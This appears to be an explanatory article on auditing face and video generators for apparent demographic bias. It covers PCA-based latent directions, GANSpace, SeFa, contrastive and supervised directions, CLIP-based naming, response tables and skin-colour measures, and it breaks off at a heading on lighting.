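# Auditing face and video generators through unsupervised latent directions: skin colour, gender, age and hair

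## Latent spaces, principal components and apparent demographic attributes

A face generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face, usually one that belongs to no real person. Changing the numbers can turn the head, lighten the hair, darken the skin, or turn a face that most viewers would call a man's into one they would call a woman's. Since about 2020, researchers have used fairly simple statistics, mainly principal component analysis, to find which changes have which effects without first labelling any faces. Auditors, who examine models for bias, have adopted the method because they don't have to list attributes in advance. How much they can learn about bias this way is less clear, and depends on how a few terms are defined.

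### Generators and their latent vectors

A generator is a function G that takes a vector z and returns an image G(z). The vector is called latent because the viewer sees the image but not the vector. The latent space is the space of all such vectors, and nearby points in it usually give similar images. If each vector has 512 numbers, the space has 512 dimensions. By comparison, a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million values.

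In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, engineers train two networks against each other: a generator that produces pictures and a second network that scores how closely they resemble real photographs. After training, they keep the generator, which turns a random vector, z, into a complete picture in one pass. Each coordinate of z is usually drawn from a normal distribution. In StyleGAN, the family of GANs behind much of the research on faces, a small network first converts z into a second vector, w, which controls every layer of the generator. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) computed its StyleGAN principal components from samples of w.

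A diffusion model starts from an array of random noise and removes some of the noise at each of a series of steps, usually guided by a text prompt. It has no single latent vector, so directions could lie in the starting noise, the partly denoised arrays, the vectors that represent the prompt, or the activations inside the network. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the array down to a small middle layer and then expands it again. Researchers call the activations at that middle layer h-space, and they have found many semantic directions there. The activations differ from one step to the next, so a single picture has a series of h-space codes. Newer models often replace the U-Net with a transformer, which usually has no such narrow middle layer.

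A video autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses real footage into a code made of latent vectors, and a decoder, which rebuilds the footage from that code. Some designs divide the code into a static code, which all frames share and which carries appearance, and a separate code for each frame, which carries motion. If the division works, the static code holds skin colour and apparent age, while the per-frame codes hold movements such as nodding. The autoencoders in current text-to-video systems mostly compress blocks of neighbouring frames into one grid of numbers, without this division. GAN codes are drawn at random, but autoencoder codes come from whatever footage the researcher feeds in, so an audit based on statistics of autoencoder codes describes the footage as well as the model.

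The contents of a latent space also depend on the training data, and four datasets recur in this research. FFHQ holds 70,000 high-resolution portraits from Flickr. CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes such as "Young", "Male" and "Heavy Makeup". VoxCeleb is a large set of clips of celebrities speaking, mostly in YouTube interviews. CelebV-HQ holds about 35,000 short, high-quality clips of celebrities' faces, labelled for appearance, action and emotion.

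### Directions, traversals and principal components

A direction is a vector d that one adds, in varying amounts, to a latent code. A traversal is a row of images G(z + αd), where z is the latent code of a face, called the starting image, and α takes a series of values, say from −2 to 2.

Researchers can find latent directions with or without labels. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) found supervised directions in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They trained a GAN on CelebA, inferred the codes of photographs with and without a given label, fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of codes, and took the vector perpendicular to that boundary. An unsupervised direction comes from the codes alone, and somebody names it only after looking at the traversal.

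Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the commonest source of unsupervised directions. It takes a sample of N codes, w₁ to w_N, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the mean code μ and subtract it from every code, which centres the sample.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − μ)(wᵢ − μ)ᵀ, which records how each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the unit vectors v for which Cv = λv. Multiplying by C stretches such a vector and leaves its line unchanged.
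4. Rank them by eigenvalue λ, which equals the variance of the sample along v.

The ranked vectors are the principal components. They are mutually perpendicular, and the first points in the direction in which the sample varies most. For example, if the codes have two coordinates, each with variance 5, and the covariance between them is 4, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The first component is then the diagonal along which both coordinates rise together, and it accounts for 90% of the variance.

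Centring the data is easy to overlook. In their teaching notes *Principal Component Analysis*, Estrada, Jepson and Fleet (2004) show that without it, the first eigenvector points from the origin toward the mean of the data, so it reflects where the sample lies more than how it varies.

None of the four steps refers to faces. A component may have a large eigenvalue because it turns the head, while a component that changes a socially important attribute may have a small one. The sign of a component is also arbitrary. If v is a component, so is −v, and which end of a "gender" component counts as positive depends on the software.

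### Eigenfaces

PCA of faces is older than neural generators. Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, applied it directly to the pixels of 115 pictures of passing students at Brown University. They subtracted the average face from each picture. The eigenvectors of what remained are themselves pictures, which they called eigenpictures. With pictures cropped to the eyes and nose, they could reproduce a face to within 3% error from about 40 numbers, the weights on the leading eigenpictures. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, built a system that recognised people by comparing the weights of a new face with the stored weights of known people. They called the vectors eigenfaces, which is now the usual name.

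An eigenface model is a small generator. Its latent code is the list of weights, its directions are the eigenfaces, and its output is the average face plus the weighted sum of the eigenfaces. Because the model is linear, a long traversal produces an image that looks like a double exposure, where a GAN would produce another plausible face.

The approach was also demographically narrow from the start, because Sirovich and Kirby wanted a homogeneous sample and chose "smooth-skinned caucasian males". They then tried the system on two women from outside the sample and got errors of 3.9% and 2.4%. They concluded that the cropped features hardly depend on gender as long as nobody wears makeup, but two faces are weak evidence for that.

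O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (1991), in *Classifying Faces by Race and Sex Using an Autoassociative Memory*, examined what information the leading components carry. They used 167 photographs of young adults without beards or glasses. About half were of Japanese people and half of Caucasian people, and about half of each group were male. They stored 80 of the faces in an autoassociative memory, a simple network whose stored matrix has eigenvectors much like eigenfaces, and described all 167 by their weights on the first seven eigenvectors. The weight on the second eigenvector alone classified race correctly for 88.6% of the faces, and the weight on the first alone did so for 74.8%. No single eigenvector was enough to classify sex, but the sum of the first four weights classified it correctly for 74.3% of the faces.

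So leading components do carry race and sex information, even when they are extracted without labels. The percentages need some care because the classification did use labels. The cut-off was the midpoint between the average weights of the two groups, computed on the same faces that the researchers then scored. The encoding also sharpened lines before the analysis, so shape and edges probably counted for more than skin tone. Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski (1990), in *SEXNET*, trained a network on sex labels and reached an average error of 8.1%, against 11.6% for human viewers. They used different photographs, so the gap between that error and the 25.7% of O'Toole and colleagues only roughly indicates how much training on labels helps.

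O'Toole and colleagues also varied the racial mix of the stored faces. The first eigenvector looked Caucasian when 95% of the faces were Caucasian, and Japanese when 95% were Japanese. This is not very surprising, because they describe no subtraction of the average face. Without that step, the first eigenvector would lie close to the average, which resembles the majority. A companion study, *Simulating the "other-race effect" as a problem in perceptual learning* (O'Toole, Deffenbacher and colleagues, 1991), gives stronger evidence that components from an unbalanced sample describe the larger group in finer detail. Such a network, trained on a majority and a minority race, reconstructed new faces of the majority better. The reconstructed minority faces also resembled one another more.

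### Apparent attributes

The researchers in those experiments treated "race" and "sex" as facts about the people in the photographs. This is impossible with most later material. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) points out that labels for web images can capture only perceived gender, which is judged from clothes, hair and facial features, and that the person may identify differently. Similarly, a photograph shows only a person's apparent age. Skin colour can be read from the pixels, but these also depend on the lighting and the camera, and skin colour is not the same as race.

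Race categories are the least reliable of these readings. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, showed faces to 19 human raters as part of an audit of eight text-to-image models. The raters identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The team merged those three groups into "Others" and attributes the confusion more to the limits of judging race by sight than to a defect in its software.

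A generated face has no true demographic label because, unlike with a photograph, there is no person to ask. *Stereotype-Free Classification of Fictitious Faces* (2020) made this point about GANs. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, therefore use "female image subject" for the perceived demographics of a picture, and Wei and colleagues count "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces.

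It is therefore unclear what would make an attribute classifier correct. These separate models score each image for apparent gender, age and similar attributes. Wei and colleagues treated the prompt as the correct answer. They requested, for instance, "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female" and checked whether the classifier's label matched. For gender, the match was nearly perfect. This is useful evidence, but it shows that the generator and classifier share visual conventions. If both treat long hair as female, their results will match on every long-haired face.

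Denton and colleagues drew a stricter conclusion and refused to manipulate CelebA's "Male" attribute. The label treats gender as binary and visible, and celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression, so the resulting direction would alter a set of conventional signs and risk presenting them as gender itself. They advise researchers to keep to observable characteristics. The same objection applies to unsupervised methods. PCA uses no gender labels, but a person adds one when they look at a traversal and call it "gender".

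### Encoding, skew and entanglement

People who say that a generator "has learned a gender bias" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a model encodes an attribute, meaning that some change in the latent code, with everything else fixed, changes how viewers or a classifier perceive that attribute in the face. Abdel Magid and colleagues showed this in diffusion models. They began with images of particular groups and prompts that named no group, then adjusted only the starting noise to raise the score from a reward model, a network that rates picture quality. With two of the reward models, more than 80% of the images of Black subjects ended up classified as White. The drift toward White faces is evidence about the reward models, but it also shows that changing the noise alone can change apparent race. Encoding an attribute is not a fault in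 itself, since a generator that couldn't vary it could draw only one kind of face.

A generator is skewed if some groups appear among its ordinary outputs more often than they should. Establishing this requires a large random sample of outputs and a decision about whether the groups' shares should be equal or should match the world's population or the training set. Wei and colleagues found that people who appear to be between 20 and 39 make up over 80% of the faces from six of their eight models. Young Black women appeared at an average rate of 1.3%, a quarter of what the team would expect from an unbiased generator. A traversal cannot provide such figures, because it shows what the generator can produce along a path through latent space, but not how often those outputs occur in ordinary use.

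Entanglement means that one direction changes several attributes at once. When Denton and colleagues moved along their heavy-makeup direction, beards sometimes appeared or vanished and hair changed length. They attribute this to correlations in CelebA. A later audit, *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), reports that labels for youth, cosmetics and adornment cluster together, while those for facial hair, signs of ageing and formal wear cluster with "Male".

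A generator's output can be skewed even when its attributes are not entangled. Suppose a toy generator's code has two independent coordinates, x and y, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. A face looks female when x is above 0 and old when y is above 1.28. The code encodes both attributes, and each has a direction that changes it without changing the other, but only about one face in ten looks old.

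Suppose the rule for age changes so that a face reads as young whenever x + y is above 0. Half of all faces are female and half are young, so counting each attribute separately would reveal no imbalance. But three quarters of the female faces are young, compared with one quarter of the male ones, and increasing x makes a face both more female and younger. The model can still separate the two attributes, because raising x and lowering y by the same amount changes apparent gender without changing apparent age. An auditor who tested only x might wrongly report that it cannot, because the entanglement comes from the choice of direction. The uneven pairing of gender with age is a property of the generator's output, whichever direction the auditor chooses.

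## How unsupervised directions are extracted

An audit's findings depend partly on how the auditor obtained the directions, because the choice of direction can cause entanglement. Some methods look for directions in which latent codes vary most, some for directions to which the generator responds most strongly, and others for directions whose edits a network can easily tell apart.

### GANSpace

PCA of StyleGAN's random input z would be useless. The coordinates of z are independent and have equal variance, so the codes form a round cloud in which no direction stands out. The small network M that converts z into w stretches this cloud unevenly, and Härkönen and colleagues extract its longest axes:

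1. Draw N random vectors z.
2. Convert each one into w = M(z).
3. Run PCA on the N vectors w. The components, ranked by variance, become the columns of a matrix V.
4. To edit a face whose code is w, choose a list of amounts x, one for each component, and compute w′ = w + Vx.
5. Generate the image from w′ and look at it.

Varying one entry of x while keeping the others at zero gives a traversal along a single component. The GANSpace software has a slider for each entry, so users can browse and name the components. The components are numbered from 0, so v0 is the one with the most variance.

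Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues set N at one million in their *Supplementary Material*. The computation takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer, since the first three steps use only the small network and generate no pictures. For the StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance, the first 200 for 92.5% and the first 400 for 98.5%. If the variance were spread equally across the components, any 100 would account for just under 20%. When the team rebuilt random faces from the first 100 components alone, nearly all the facial detail survived.

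Variance in w is only a rough guide to how much the picture changes, so an attribute an auditor cares about could easily lie in the last 15% of the variance.

In a StyleGAN2 model of cats, Härkönen and colleagues held the first eight principal coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504. The cats' pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while their appearance changed. As a control, the team held eight random directions fixed instead, and almost everything changed. So, at least for pose, the leading components isolate variation that random directions do not.

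PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Härkönen and colleagues therefore measured the mutual information between pairs of coordinates, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. It never exceeded 0.3 bits, while each coordinate carried between 6.9 and 8.7 bits. The distribution of each coordinate also had a single peak and a roughly normal shape, with no separate clusters for, say, faces with and without eyeglasses. Coordinates can still be entangled even if they are independent.

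How far a user can move along a component varies a lot. The first ten or so components work well up to two standard deviations from the mean, but beyond that the faces stop looking realistic. Component v37, applied to the early layers to make faces rounder, can work up to 20 standard deviations from the mean. Later components have smaller standard deviations, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, the generator would practically never produce a face 20 standard deviations from the mean by chance.

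### Layer-wise edits

StyleGAN's layers can receive different latent codes w, so a user can add a component to the code entering some layers and leave the others unchanged. Härkönen and colleagues write such an edit as E(component, layers). For example, E(v10, 7-8) changes hair colour by adding component v10 at layers 7 and 8 only. Components and layers are both numbered from 0, so these are the eleventh component and the eighth and ninth layers.

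Applying a direction to only some layers often removes entanglement. For example, the direction v1 turns the head and changes apparent gender when applied to all layers, but mostly turns the head when applied only to layers 0 to 2.

A person, not PCA, chooses the layers at which each component is applied, by trying ranges and looking at the results. A generator with 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, which gives 17,100 edits for the first 100 components, so it isn't surprising that some look clean. An auditor who reports only the cleanest edit is reporting the result of a search, and should also report the effect of applying the component at every layer.

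### BigGAN

BigGAN, which generates pictures of a thousand kinds of animals and objects, has no w. Härkönen and colleagues instead run PCA inside the network and carry the result back to z. They sample vectors zⱼ, record the activations yⱼ at the first linear layer, and compute the components of those activations. Each sample then has a coordinate xⱼ along a given component. To find the matching direction u in the latent space, they choose the u that minimises

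Σⱼ ‖u xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

over a fresh set of samples. The solution is u = Σ xⱼzⱼ / Σ xⱼ². This is a weighted sum of the latent vectors, in which samples far along the component count most and those on its negative side count negatively. The user then edits by adding multiples of u to z. The whole computation takes about an hour and a half.

BigGAN also feeds z into its intermediate layers, so varying those inputs separately allows layer-wise edits. The team found these edits subjectively more entangled than StyleGAN's, since BigGAN's training never gave different layers different codes.

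Researchers have since applied the method to models other than GANs. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applies PCA to the vectors that represent a person's identity in a text-to-image model. The resulting components change apparent age smoothly but often alter several parts of the face together.

### Age and glasses

A small example shows why PCA tends to produce such mixtures. Suppose a latent code has two coordinates, one that controls only age and one that controls only glasses. Each has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, because older people in the training data wear glasses more often. The covariance matrix C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so

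C(1, 1) = (3, 3) = 3 × (1, 1)

C(1, −1) = (1, −1) = 1 × (1, −1)

The components are therefore the two equal mixtures of age and glasses, with variances 3 and 1. The first runs from "younger without glasses" to "older with glasses" and accounts for 75% of the variance. The second runs from "younger with glasses" to "older without glasses". PCA does not return an axis that changes only age, although this generator has one.

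A weaker correlation wouldn't help. As long as the two variances are equal, any positive covariance c gives the same two mixtures, with variances 2 + c and 2 − c.

If the covariance is exactly 0, C is twice the identity matrix, and every direction is an eigenvector with variance 2. A pair that includes "older" is then a valid answer, but so is any other perpendicular pair. *Seven confluence principles*, a chemistry paper that uses PCA, gives the general rule that when eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is equally good. Software will still return one pair, which depends on random variation in the sample. The same would happen with StyleGAN's z.

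PCA recovers the age axis only if age and glasses are uncorrelated and have different variances, for example 3 and 1. The result also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. In the original example, doubling the glasses coordinate would change the covariance matrix from rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) to rows (2, 2) and (2, 8), and the first component would contain 3.3 times as much glasses as age. In a real generator, the scales are a by-product of training.

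### SeFa

Sampling can be avoided altogether. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, look only at the generator's weights. Their method, SeFa, starts from the first step that the generator applies to a latent code, which is usually linear: y = Az + b. Moving the code by αn changes y by αAn, whatever the starting image. If An is zero, the edit does nothing. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the unit vector n that makes ‖An‖² as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with the length of n fixed at 1, gives

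AᵀA n = λn

so the directions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, ranked by eigenvalue. This takes less than a second. For StyleGAN, A is the set of weights through which the layers read their code, and a user can stack the weights of all layers or only some.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights. GANSpace's regression yields the same directions as SeFa when both use the same linear layer, the codes z are spread equally in all directions, and GANSpace has enough samples. In that case, the layer's output varies most where its weights stretch the codes most.

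For StyleGAN, the two methods can rank directions differently. GANSpace ranks them by how much w varies along them, while SeFa ranks them by how much a step of fixed length changes the layers' output. SeFa can therefore place a direction near the top even if w hardly varies along it. Such a direction is even less related to ordinary outputs than a GANSpace component is.

Shen and Zhou, who invented SeFa, compared it with GANSpace on faces from StyleGAN. SeFa did modestly better. Users judged that it changed the intended attribute more adequately in 59% of cases, against 41% for GANSpace, and it also preserved skin colour better when it turned the head.

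### Edits that a network can tell apart

A different idea is to train the directions themselves. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, keep the generator fixed and train K candidate directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. At each step they:

1. draw a random code z, one of the K directions and a step size between −6 and 6;
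2. generate one image from z and another from the shifted code;
3. show both images to the reconstructor, which guesses the direction and the size of the step;
4. adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the error.

The loss is the reconstructor's error in predicting the direction plus a quarter of its error in predicting the step size. A direction is easier to predict if it changes every image in the same recognisable way, so training favours directions whose effects differ from one another. The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise they grow very long, because a very large shift sends nearly every code to the same image, which the reconstructor can easily recognise. The step-size error term also discourages directions that collapse codes to one image.

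Voynov and Babenko trained 200 directions for a face GAN with a 512-dimensional latent space. The reconstructor identified the right direction 90% of the time, compared with 82% when the directions were the coordinate axes and 60% when they were random. Eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, also judged whether each direction consistently affected a single, easily interpreted factor. On this measure, the trained directions scored only slightly higher than the random ones (0.30 against 0.29), and the axes scored 0.22.

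On faces, the training made the directions much easier for a network to distinguish but only slightly easier for people to interpret. On handwritten digits, the gain in interpretability was large, from 0.06 for random directions to 0.47. The age-and-glasses example suggests why faces improved so little. A reconstructor can distinguish "older with glasses" from "older without glasses", so nothing in the loss pushes the directions toward age alone.

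Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, replace the second network with the generator's own activations. They move each code in a small batch along each of K directions and record how the activations at a chosen layer change. Direction k changes the activations for face i by fᵢᵏ. The contrastive training objective makes fᵢᵏ similar to fⱼᵏ, the change that the same direction causes for another face j, and dissimilar to the changes that other directions cause. Training 100 directions for StyleGAN2 took about 12 minutes on two graphics cards.

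LatentCLR also allows the direction to depend on the starting image. In its simplest version, each direction is a fixed vector, as in GANSpace. In the other versions, a matrix or a small neural network computes a separate vector for each code z. This makes the edits more flexible but harder to audit, because the same "age direction" may edit two faces differently.

Yüksel and colleagues scored 500 random faces with an age predictor before and after an edit toward old age. The average score rose from 0.27 to 0.32 with GANSpace, 0.38 with SeFa and 0.42 with LatentCLR. They caution that step sizes can't be directly converted between methods, so larger steps may explain part of the gap.

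Neither of these training methods ranks its directions, and the researcher has to choose the number of directions, K. Both teams report that too large a K produces duplicates. Olson, Liu and colleagues (2023) nevertheless built on LatentCLR in *Cross-GAN Auditing* to compare pairs of GANs, partly because LatentCLR's loss is flexible and does not require perpendicular directions.

### Models with ordered axes

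Other methods build ordered axes into the model from the start instead of analysing a finished generator. *PCAAE* (2020) trains an autoencoder with a single latent number, then adds more one at a time, fixing the meaning of each before adding the next and discouraging dependence between them. In *EigenGAN*, He, Kan and Shan (2021) give each layer of a GAN its own small set of perpendicular directions, with learned weights for their importance. They prove that a one-layer linear version recovers the principal components exactly. This guarantee does not extend to the full network, and they report that directions in the deep layers, which control high-level attributes, are likely to be entangled.

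Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-VAE*, put PCA inside an autoencoder. The encoder turns a photograph into a feature vector h, and a PCA layer replaces it with

ĥ = CCᵀ(h − μ) + μ

where μ is a running mean and the columns of C are the current components. The decoder rebuilds the photograph from ĥ. During training, a procedure called Oja's rule updates C after every batch. It nudges each component toward the direction in which the batch varies most, after subtracting what the higher-ranked components already cover. The encoder learns at the same time, so its features can adapt to the components, whereas GANSpace has to take w as it is.

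Lu and colleagues trained the model on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-quality celebrity photographs. In a version with one code per image, the first five components changed background brightness, head pose, masculine or feminine facial structure, shading and the amount of hair. Later components mixed attributes. Moving along the eighth made a face sadder and more masculine in one direction, and happier and more feminine in the other. The tenth tended to add sunglasses along with masculine features. They attribute these pairings to the training photographs, so building PCA into the model did not remove the problem of age and glasses changing together.

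This approach has been tested only on reconstructing photographs, not yet on sampling new faces from the model. An auditor also cannot use it on somebody else's generator, because it requires training a new one.

### Supervised directions

InterFaceGAN is the usual supervised alternative. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained an attribute classifier on CelebA's labels. They then generated 500,000 faces and scored each for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They used a linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of codes. The direction for the attribute is the unit vector n perpendicular to that boundary. Denton and colleagues defined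 their directions in the same way, but started from photographs.

The boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of the faces in held-out clear cases. On the remaining 480,000 faces, the age boundary was 75% accurate, partly because the classifier is unreliable for people who look middle-aged.

A supervised direction is labelled from the start, but it can still be entangled with other attributes. If latent codes are spread evenly in all directions and each attribute's score rises in proportion to n·z, where n is the attribute's direction and z is the code, the correlation between two attributes equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. Measurements on PGGAN, an older face GAN, come close to this. Among generated faces, the correlation between age and eyeglasses was 0.35 and the cosine was 0.38, while for age and gender the correlation was 0.42 and the cosine was 0.49. In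 a longer version of the work, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the correlations among generated faces were also very close to those among the training photographs.

Shen and colleagues correct for this by projection. To change age without changing glasses, they use

n_age − (n_age · n_glasses) n_glasses

The age and glasses directions have a cosine of 0.38, so a step along the original age direction raises the glasses score by 0.38 for every unit of age. A step along the corrected direction leaves the glasses score unchanged and still raises age by 0.86. The correction requires a glasses direction, and therefore labels for glasses. It cannot be used to improve PCA components, because they are already perpendicular and projection would not change them.

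Perpendicular directions can also be entangled. In StyleGAN's w space, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that added eyeglasses even though it was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so projecting out the eyeglasses direction had almost no effect. Right angles between components are therefore weak evidence that the attributes are separate.

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on PGGAN. InterFaceGAN's supervised eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24, but it raised the gender score, which increases toward "male", by 0.37. SeFa's closest match for eyeglasses did worse, raising eyeglasses by only 0.09, gender by 0.55 and age by 0.46, exactly the same scores as its gender direction. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation for SeFa's objective to pick up. Supervision helped here because someone had labelled glasses, but it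 would not have revealed the varied hairstyles that SeFa found, for which no yes-or-no label existed.

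## How a direction is named and its effect measured

PCA, SeFa and the trained methods return vectors without names. To report that "component 4 changes apparent age", an auditor first has to connect that vector with the word "age", then measure how much apparent age changes and what else changes with it.

### Viewers and classifiers

The simplest way to name a direction is to look at traversals from several starting images, as GANSpace's users do. A viewer can notice changes nobody anticipated, but the name depends on the viewer and the starting faces. A direction that lengthens hair and narrows the jaw may look like "hair length" on short-haired men and like "jaw shape" on women whose hair is already long.

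Instead of judging by eye, the user can score the images at both ends of many traversals with attribute classifiers and name the direction after the attribute that changes most. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) uses a fairly typical set of tools for scoring generated faces: the open-source package DeepFace for age, STONE for skin lightness, and a third model for 40 CelebA-style attributes. A general-purpose model can also classify the images. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) send each picture to Gemini 2.5 Flash and ask it to choose one of five racial categories.

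Classifiers are fast and consistent, but they score only a fixed list of attributes, so relying on them loses much of the advantage of unsupervised directions. If a direction adds headscarves and no classifier scores headscarves, the direction will get no name or will be named after something else that changes with them.

### Words from CLIP

CLIP offers a much longer list. It is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the internet. Both produce vectors in the same space, and a picture's vector points in roughly the same direction as the vector of a caption that fits it. Femiani, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP2StyleGAN*, use this to find directions and name them automatically:

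1. Convert each FFHQ photograph into a CLIP vector of 512 numbers. A sample of 100,000 StyleGAN images also works.
2. Subtract the mean vector. For FFHQ, the mean is closest to words such as "person" and "headshot", which fit every picture and so cannot describe a difference.
3. Run PCA on the centred vectors.
4. Rank the images along each component, and take the 100 at the top and the 100 at the bottom.
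5. Average the vectors of the top 100 and search a word list for the best match. The search places each word in a phrase such as "a picture of a …", adjusts a weight for every word by gradient descent, and penalises solutions that spread the weight over many words.
6. Remove near-synonyms. If unrelated words remain, treat the component as entangled and split it into one direction per word.
7. Convert the top and bottom images into StyleGAN codes and fit an editing direction to the two groups, as in InterFaceGAN.

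The first component for FFHQ, for example, received words for both children and smiling, and the team split it into "Kids" and "Smile".

PCA here runs on CLIP's vectors, not the generator's codes, so the components describe how faces differ in CLIP's representation. The final step is a supervised fit to labels from CLIP. To name a GANSpace component, an auditor would instead generate images at the two ends of its traversals, convert them into CLIP vectors, and start the word search from those vectors.

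The list of candidate labels needs a lot of filtering. When Femiani and colleagues matched individual portraits against the unfiltered list, people's names dominated the results and slurs appeared. For one group of faces, "csgo", the name of a video game, scored higher than "male". They removed proper nouns and non-English words automatically and offensive words by hand. They also left some directions out of the paper because they found the labels offensive. This filtering is sensible for an editing tool, but an auditor might want the removed words, and Femiani and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered list could help to reveal bias. That bias may come from CLIP, though, and not from the generator. The label "engineer", for example, shows only that CLIP associates those faces with engineers.

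Femiani and colleagues also tested their labels on people. They made 342 pairs of images, each showing a face before and after one of six edits, and asked three crowd workers per pair for three words describing the difference. Between 63% and 88% of the words agreed with the automatic label, depending on the edit. "Hair" made up 14% of the words for the edit labelled "female, women" and 18% for "male, adult". An open question like this is useful because it can reveal side effects that nobody asked about. Their other test is weaker because it used CLIP to score the edits, and CLIP had also chosen the words and the example images. In that test, the "Kids" edit scored 0.83, against 0.34 for its GANSpace counterpart.

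### The response table

A name does not show how strong an effect is or what comes with it. A response table does, with one row for each direction and one column for each attribute. For direction k and attribute j, the entry is the average change in the attribute score between the edited and the unedited image:

Rₖⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ [sⱼ(G(zᵢ + αdₖ)) − sⱼ(G(zᵢ))]

Here z₁ to zₙ are the codes of n starting images, dₖ is the direction, α is the step size and sⱼ is the score for attribute j. Shen and Zhou's reported scores for SeFa's eyeglasses and gender directions form a small table of this kind.

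The following figures are invented. They show three directions, each with the same step size.

| Direction (invented example) | Feminine appearance (0 to 1) | Hair length (cm) | Apparent age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gender" | +0.60 | +12 | −6 |
| "Hair length" | +0.16 | +15 | −1.5 |
| "Age" | −0.08 | −3 | +21 |

The columns have different units, but dividing each by the standard deviation of that score among the generator's ordinary outputs makes them comparable. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.4 for apparent gender, 10 cm for hair length and 15 years for apparent age. The "gender" row then becomes 1.5, 1.2 and −0.4. The direction changes hair length almost as much as apparent gender, and it also makes people look younger. If an auditor moved faces along this direction and another model then treated them differently, the cause could be gender, hair length or age.

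The auditor can also use the table to correct for the change in hair length. In the same units, the "hair length" row is 0.4, 1.5 and −0.1. Taking one step along "gender" and 0.8 of a step backward along "hair length" should leave hair length unchanged, since 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0. This combined edit should still raise feminine appearance by 1.18 and lower age by 0.32. These figures assume that the effects add up, which the auditor has to check by generating the combined edit and scoring it.

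A table of average responses should also give the spread across starting images, because a direction that lightens half of the faces and darkens the other half by the same amount has an average response of zero. The table should state the step size, since a larger step usually produces larger entries in every column.

If the starting image is a real photograph, the baseline should be the generator's reconstruction of it. Converting a photograph into a latent code and back can change the background or the gaze before any editing. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) compares edited faces with reconstructions for this reason.

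### Measuring skin colour

An auditor can calculate a skin colour score directly from the pixels. Most researchers first convert the pixels to CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception. Its L* axis measures lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b* axis from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

The commonest single number is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

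ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

A higher angle means lighter skin. Researchers often divide the angles into six classes, usually "very light" above 55 degrees, "light" from 41 to 55, "intermediate" from 28 to 41, "tan" from 10 to 28, "brown" from −30 to 10, and "dark" below −30.

Two other scales use categories from the start. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from type I, which always burns in the sun and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick first devised it for white patients and later added types for brown and black skin. A generated face has no reaction to the sun, so its Fitzpatrick type can only be guessed from its colour. Thong and colleagues note that even for real people, types derived from the ITA agree poorly with experts' judgements. The newer Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk designed to represent a wider range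 of people, has ten reference colours from light to dark.

All three scales run from light to dark, and Thong and colleagues argue that this leaves out a second dimension. They add the hue angle,

h* = arctan(b* / a*), in degrees

which for skin runs from red at 0 to yellow at 90. They measured both L* and hue in the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits of people who reported their own ethnicity. Lightness alone separated the Black and White subjects. It did not separate the Asian subjects from the White and Latino ones, but the Asian subjects were mostly on the yellow side in hue. A data collector who checked only lightness could cover the whole range with Black and White people and never notice that other skin colours were missing. In FFHQ, Thong and colleagues classed 34% of faces as dark but under 5% as both dark and yellow.

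Hue also helps to describe directions. Thong and colleagues fitted one supervised direction in StyleGAN3 to lightness and another to hue, and in the examples they show, each changes only the measure it was fitted to. A direction fitted to CelebA's "Pale" label changed both. A response table with only an ITA column could not show this difference, because the ITA mixes lightness with yellowness.

### Lighting

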